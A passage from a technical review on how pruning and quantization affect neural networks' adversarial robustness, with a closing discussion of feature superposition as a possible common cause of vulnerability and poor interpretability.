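The Swin results are more convincing because clean accuracy barely changed while accuracy under attack fell by 30 points. Testing only clean accuracy would not have revealed the drop. With mild penalties, both networks lost only two or three points under attack.

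Adversarial training didn't remove the effect. When attacked images made up half of every training batch, networks were more robust overall, but compressibility still lowered their robustness by about the same proportion. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, replaced its final layer, and trained only the new layer on CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the CIFAR-10 classifier was.

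Other tests support the proposed mechanism. Attacks on 100 images spread over all 20 leading singular directions in an ordinary network but clustered on a few in a compressible one. An attack that uses only the network's outputs found the same directions, though it took about 200 steps, compared with 6 for PGD.

A few sensitive directions should also make it easier to find a universal adversarial example, a single perturbation that fools the network on many images. Compressibility did make networks easier to fool this way. Scaling up all the weights made networks easier to fool one image at a time, but not with a universal perturbation. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their size.

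Training for compressibility may still be the better choice for an engineer who must remove most of a network's filters. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the compressible version was less robust than the unpruned ordinary one no matter how many filters the researchers removed. But the ordinary network deteriorated quickly under heavy pruning, and beyond some point the compressible one was both more accurate and more robust. More robustness was preserved when the researchers limited the differences between the largest filters during training and let the amount of pruning vary from layer to layer.

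### Earlier results in both directions

The first studies of pruning and robustness disagreed. In 2018, Wang and others found that pruned networks did worse than the originals under the one-step attack, and that PGD defeated both. The same year, Guo and colleagues reported that moderately sparse networks were more robust than dense ones, but that robustness fell at higher sparsity. They removed individual weights from small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, and tested them with four attacks. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives networks with less than 5% of their weights left as an example of harmful sparsity.

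Jordao and Pedrini reported in 2021 that removing whole filters or layers improved robustness too. Vora, Patwari and colleagues found little change either way in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023). They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four ordinarily trained networks, trained the networks further after each round of pruning, and tested them with seven attacks. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a VGG-19 network scored 7.7% under PGD before pruning and between 7.3% and 8.3% afterwards.

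That benchmark can't settle the question, because Vora and colleagues computed every attack on the unpruned network and then tested the pruned ones on the same images. Such an attack is realistic when the original model is public, but the benchmark doesn't test an attacker who has the pruned network's own gradients. The unpruned networks' accuracy under PGD was also already below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so pruning could hardly lower it.

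Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the contradictory findings. They judged that the studies with favourable results on pruning had considerably more experimental evidence. However, neither Guo and colleagues nor Jordao and Pedrini had used projected gradient descent (PGD).

The results on quantization were just as mixed. Galloway and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 1 or −1 and saw slightly better robustness against certain attacks. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary quantization of activations made networks less robust, whereas Wijayanto and colleagues found that quantization could help.

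### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they examined different types of compression. Guo and colleagues removed single weights, which can lower the sum of a neuron's absolute weights and so protect it against changes spread over many pixels. Barsbey and colleagues studied dominant neurons and directions. They found that a penalty on single weights partly offset the harm from dominant neurons, but not the harm from concentrating the weight in a few singular directions.

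Compression can also shrink the weights overall, and smaller weights amplify attacks less. The standard form of the neuron penalty shrinks weights in this way. When Barsbey and colleagues used it, robustness rose slightly at very low penalty strengths, then fell as the effect of concentration outweighed the benefit of smaller weights. Guo and colleagues also saw robustness rise and then fall, although they compressed their networks differently.

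Pavlitska and colleagues note that both favourable pruning studies included retraining, and they conclude that omitting it greatly weakens robustness. Jordao and Pedrini also used augmented images (altered copies of the training pictures) for retraining, which may account for some of their improvement. But retraining doesn't reliably restore robustness. Barsbey and colleagues found that robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy as they pruned more and retrained, even when the retraining included attacked images. Because clean accuracy can recover when robustness doesn't, good clean accuracy after pruning is weak evidence of robustness.

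Weak attacks can make any compressed network look safe. Quantizing activations can weaken gradient-based attacks such as PGD, because rounding can hide the gradient they use, just as it does for saliency maps. A quantized network can therefore survive PGD without being robust. Suppose a layer rounds its activations to the nearest 0.1. Raising an activation from 0.53 to 0.56 would change the layer's output from 0.5 to 0.6, but the gradient at 0.53 is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

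To check for hidden gradients, researchers can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, prepare the attack on a full-precision copy of the network, or use an attack that needs only the network's outputs. If any of these succeeds more often than ordinary PGD, the PGD result overstated the network's robustness. Gui and colleagues warned in 2019 that other researchers had easily broken defences of this kind. Pruned networks don't have this problem, because removing weights doesn't flatten the output. Square Attack, which needs only the outputs, also confirmed the pattern that Barsbey and colleagues found.

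Rounding can also actually raise or lower a network's robustness. If a layer rounds to the nearest tenth, a change from 0.53 to 0.54 disappears, but a change from 0.54 to 0.56 becomes five times as large. A perturbation that has grown in earlier layers is more likely to cross a rounding threshold. This may be why Lin and colleagues found quantized networks more robust than full-precision ones after limiting how much each layer could amplify its input.

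### Pruning and training for robustness together

Adversarial pruning methods choose which weights to keep by the loss under attack instead of the loss on clean images. With a mask m that has a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight removed, the objective is

```
minimise over θ and m:   average over (x, y) of  [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of  L(θ·m, x + r, y) ]
with at most k ones in m
```

Trying every mask is impossible, since even a layer with 100 weights has about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 of them. HYDRA, a method by Sehwag and colleagues, instead gives each weight of an adversarially trained network an importance score and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss under attack. It then removes the weights with the lowest scores, so it can keep a small weight if robustness depends on it. Finally, it trains the remaining weights adversarially again.

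Gui and colleagues combined pruning, low-rank approximation and quantization in a single method. Each weight matrix takes the form

```
W = U·V + C
with at most k non-zero entries in all the matrices U, V and C together,
and at most 2^b different non-zero values in each matrix
```

Training cycles through attacking the images, updating the matrices, keeping only the k largest entries, and grouping the entries into a few shared values. The savings from keeping fewer weights and using fewer bits for each one multiply. A small MNIST network with 430,000 weights of 32 bits needs about 13.8 million bits. Keeping a tenth of the entries at 8 bits each would leave about 344,000 bits, a fortieth of the original, plus the space needed to record their positions. Gui and colleagues report a better balance of size, accuracy and robustness than from applying existing compression methods and adversarial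 training one after the other.

There is good reason to start with a large network even if the final one has to be small. Ye and colleagues found that pruned networks could be both accurate and robust at sizes where networks adversarially trained from scratch were not. Capacity may therefore matter more during adversarial training than afterwards.

It is less clear that sophisticated ways of choosing which weights to remove justify their added complexity. Piras and colleagues found 26 adversarial pruning methods, of which 15 prune after training, 6 before and 5 during it. Only nine of the original evaluations used AutoAttack, partly because some predate it, and three ran PGD for fewer than ten steps. Piras and colleagues therefore retested the available methods with stronger attacks, mainly on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. According to Barsbey and colleagues, this benchmark showed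 that the methods were only marginally better than pruning by weight size. One possible reason is that adversarial training provides most of the robustness, whichever weights a method removes.

Some of these methods may work for reasons their designers didn't intend. Barsbey and colleagues applied two of them, HARP and grouped kernel pruning, and measured the largest sum of absolute weights in any neuron. Both methods kept this sum lower than simpler pruning did, although neither was designed to. Adversarial training can't explain the result for grouped kernel pruning, which doesn't use it.

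### Refusals in compressed language models

For a language model, safety usually means refusing harmful requests, and an attacker looks for wording that gets past the refusal. A reworded request isn't a small change in any norm, so neither the theorem on size nor the bounds on amplification cover it.

Compression could still weaken refusals without affecting ordinary test scores. Many methods decide what to keep by measuring how much removing each part raises the loss on a sample of text. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a harmful request, and removing a weight raises the loss by 1 only on those texts. The average loss rises by just 0.001, so the method may discard the weight. Compression could also damage the abilities needed to give a harmful answer, which would make the model less dangerous even if it refused less often. A safety test of a compressed model therefore needs to measure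 both how often it refuses and how harmful its answers are when it doesn't.

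## Superposition as a possible common cause

Superposition might explain several of these results. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. If the overlap also makes a network hard to interpret and easy to attack, superposition would connect explanation, compression and robustness.

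The argument has four steps:

1. A network that needs more features than it has neurons makes some of them share neurons. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once.
2. A neuron shared by several features responds to unrelated things, so people find it hard to interpret.
3. When features overlap, changing one also changes how the network reads the others. An attacker can therefore move an important feature by slightly changing many others.
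4. Reducing superposition should make a network easier to interpret and harder to attack. The price is capacity, because the network can represent fewer features.

The last step assumes that overlap accounts for much of the vulnerability of real networks. The third step could be true even if most successful attacks use some other weakness.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, using directions of length 1 that are 120° apart:

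```
v1 = (1, 0)      v2 = (−0.5, 0.87)      v3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

activations:            h     =  f1·v1 + f2·v2 + f3·v3
reading of feature 1:   v1·h  =  f1 − 0.5·f2 − 0.5·f3
```

A push of 1 along v1 raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and lowers the other two readings by 0.5 each. If only feature 1 is active, this causes no error, because a ReLU turns the two negative readings into 0.

An attacker can exploit the same overlap. Raising f2 and f3 by 0.1 each lowers the reading of feature 1 by 0.1, although f1 has not changed. If the attacker also lowers f1 by 0.1, the reading falls by 0.2, twice as far as it could if each feature had its own neuron. For an attack with a Euclidean limit, the overlap makes the largest possible shift √1.5 (about 1.22) times as large. With n features spread evenly over m dimensions, this factor is √(n/m), or about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

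Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, calculated as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. This works in their toy model because a feature's direction has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it ignores it. In the example above, the measure is 3/2.

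Elhage and colleagues attacked toy networks with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, that would also explain why robust networks are less accurate and easier to interpret. It might also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition matters in practice.

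### Interventions in both directions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons. They first varied how often each feature was active, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Adversarial vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

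This is evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, but the intervention also changes the data the attack is tested on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should weaken the effect they found, because fewer ReLUs pass the attacker's gradient when fewer features are active.

They then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Because the data stayed the same, this establishes the other causal direction, from robust training to less superposition. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

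Gorton and Lewis could perform only the second intervention on real networks, because they had no way to control superposition in them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that had been trained on ImageNet against Euclidean attacks of different sizes. With the same number of features allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other change that could cause the improvement.

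Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activations vary in fewer directions. An autoencoder could then reconstruct them more easily even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. The experiment's finding that adversarial training makes activations easier to reconstruct is therefore only indirect evidence about superposition.

They also found that attacked images activate more autoencoder features than clean ones. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. This is expected if attacks change many features slightly, but an autoencoder trained on clean images might also need more features to describe any unfamiliar input.

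### Predicting attacks from the overlap

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the overlap between features predicts what an attack will do. In its artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes k class scores from them. Because the rule is known, the researchers can check whether an attack changed the true class or only the network's answer.

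If W maps the input to the m dimensions, and the network reads classes a and b along the directions w_a and w_b, the best Euclidean attack from a to b is

```
change to the input   ∝   Wᵀ · (w_b − w_a)
```

In the predicted attack, each input number changes in proportion to how far its direction points from class a towards class b. The changes PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction.

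The table shows accuracy under attack in the artificial task.

| Dimensions | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The added difficulty of having more classes can't explain the whole pattern, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave only 11.1%. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The errors in that case may come from attacks that changed the true class, which don't count as adversarial examples. The experiment is the best evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, because the researchers changed the number of available dimensions directly.

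The attack depends on how the class directions are arranged as well as on the number of dimensions. Suppose a network reads two classes along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third along either (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71). In the first arrangement, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. In the second, it lowers that evidence by 1.41 for every 1 it adds to the evidence for class 2. This refines the account of low-rank layers by Barsbey and colleagues, because two layers of the same rank can have different weak points.

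The arrangement of features also affects whether attacks transfer between networks. When the input numbers were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on another. When the data had a strong pattern of features occurring together, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

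### The result in image transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, for which the attacks changed each colour value by up to 2/255. The overlap is the average absolute cosine between the directions of two classes. The correlation is between the attack's predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the new one.

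| Dimensions | Overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The high correlation in the first row shows that attacks follow the overlap when the overlap is large. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because ten scores computed from two numbers can't change independently.

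The last column is a problem for the fourth step of the hypothesis. Overlap fell to a fifth of its original value, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points, and as a share of clean accuracy it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. Widening the layer raised accuracy on blurred and noisy images from 50.2% to 77.2%, but accuracy under attack stayed low. Earlier layers may still have had plenty of superposition, so the experiment only shows that removing most of the overlap from the final layer isn't enough to make the network robust.

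One claim is that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, which may be interference between features in one network and something else in another.

### When robust training adds features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction with a measure that doesn't require knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer with N neurons, run many inputs through it and calculate

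```
p_i  =  total activation of feature i / total activation of all features
H    =  − Σ_i  p_i · log p_i
F    =  e^H         (effective features)
ψ    =  F / N       (effective features per neuron)
```

H is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all features are equally active. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is 1.18. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. In toy networks, where superposition could also be measured from the weights, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.94.

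They adversarially trained networks of different widths on MNIST digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and varied the number of classes from two to ten. The number of effective features went up in some networks and down in others:

- With two classes, it rose to as much as double that of the ordinary network. With ten, it fell by up to 60%, most of all in early layers.
- Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons lost effective features on every task. Those with 512 neurons gained them, even with ten classes.
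- In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. In a network a quarter as wide, the gain in late layers disappeared.

In what Bereska and colleagues call the abundance regime, a network has spare capacity and can add features that help it withstand attacks. In the scarcity regime, it lacks that capacity and has to drop some features. Several details don't fully fit this account. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training increased the number of effective features, but stronger training reduced it.

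These experiments show that robust training can change the number of effective features in either direction. They don't test whether changing that number would make a network more or less robust. Having more effective features doesn't always mean more interference. If ψ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the number of effective features doubles, but the layer still has enough neurons to represent them all without interference.

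The findings may be compatible with those from ImageNet. A ResNet-18 separating 1,000 classes could well be in the scarcity regime, even though one separating ten classes is not. The results do rule out the simple explanation that robust networks are easier to interpret because they always have fewer features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that in the abundance regime, features closer to human concepts may replace ones that people can't interpret, but they did not measure interpretability.

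### Superposition as a by-product

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which predict well except under attack. The network then has fewer features to fit into the same number of neurons, so superposition falls. In this account, most of the robustness could come from removing these features, and the lower superposition could be a side effect.

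Elimadi used the same toy setup of 100 features and 20 neurons, but made 30 features strong (values up to 6) and 70 weak (values up to 0.2). Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary networks kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

The setup nearly guarantees the exact match, which makes the result less impressive. The attack can change the input by up to a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 at the highest sparsity. This is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have, so an attack can overwhelm any weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also reduces accuracy very little. Whether real networks follow the same causal order depends on whether their non-robust features are similarly weak, which a toy network can't show.

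The explanation fits well with Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, in which networks learned useful patterns from adversarial changes alone. Gorton and Lewis explain that experiment differently, suggesting that the changes contain overlapping traces of features that are useful in themselves.

To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to reduce the overlap in a real network without removing any features, then attack it. Bereska and colleagues suggest using softmax linear units, an activation function designed to discourage superposition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, these units make some neurons easier to interpret but others harder, so they may move the overlap instead of removing it. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) found that classifiers built on more separated features coped better with wrong training labels, reaching 45.9% accuracy instead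 of 34.4% on a 100-class part of ImageNet when 90% of the labels were wrong. That result doesn't show that they would also resist attacks better.

### How much depends on the autoencoder

The reconstruction error and the number of effective features are both indirect measures of overlap, and both depend on how the autoencoder is trained. Bereska and colleagues found that with a weak sparsity penalty, the number of effective features kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary, because the autoencoder split single features into several. With a stronger penalty, the number levelled off. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings.

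Autoencoders with identical settings can still treat two networks differently. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, an autoencoder leaves out a single feature of strength 0.04, because the penalty for including it would exceed the reduction in reconstruction error. If adversarial training doubled all the activations, the same feature would have a strength of 0.08 and be included. The number of effective features could then rise without any change in overlap. Gorton and Lewis guarded against this by first standardizing each network's activations.

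Autoencoders trained on the same activations also find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization shared just 30% of their features. The problem was worse for designs that keep a fixed number of entries, one of the two types Gorton and Lewis used. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear carry most of the useful information. The others have little effect individually, but together they describe directions that are consistent across autoencoders. A total across features could therefore be fairly reliable even if the individual features are not.

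### What the hypothesis predicts for pruned networks

Pruning whole neurons leaves fewer dimensions for the features. If the three-feature network above loses one of its two dimensions, it can keep two features as opposite directions but has to drop the third. The number of features per dimension then rises from 1.5 to 2. If the hypothesis is right, the pruned network should be harder to interpret and easier to attack, even if the third feature was so rarely active that losing it hardly changes accuracy.

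Removing single weights could have the opposite effect, because it leaves the number of neurons unchanged and sparse weights discourage superposition.

Some networks cannot pack their features more tightly when pruned. Bereska and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, which used about 12 and 10 effective features respectively. When there were fewer dimensions than effective features, performance collapsed and the features did not start to share dimensions. This is probably because these tasks keep most features active all the time, so any overlap causes errors. A pruned network of this kind should lose accuracy before it becomes harder to interpret.

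Shared neurons also make it hard to remove one ability without damaging others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) pruned small networks to keep one group of subtasks and remove another. Pruning often didn't remove the unwanted group completely, though the result varied a lot with the random initialization.

Some earlier findings fit these predictions. Parachute concepts blurred together under pruning while accuracy held up, which could be a sign of tighter packing. Moderately sparse networks were more robust than dense ones, and may have lost fragile features first. But both findings have other explanations, and neither study measured superposition. A proper test would prune the same network by several amounts, with and without retraining, and measure overlap and accuracy under attack at each step.
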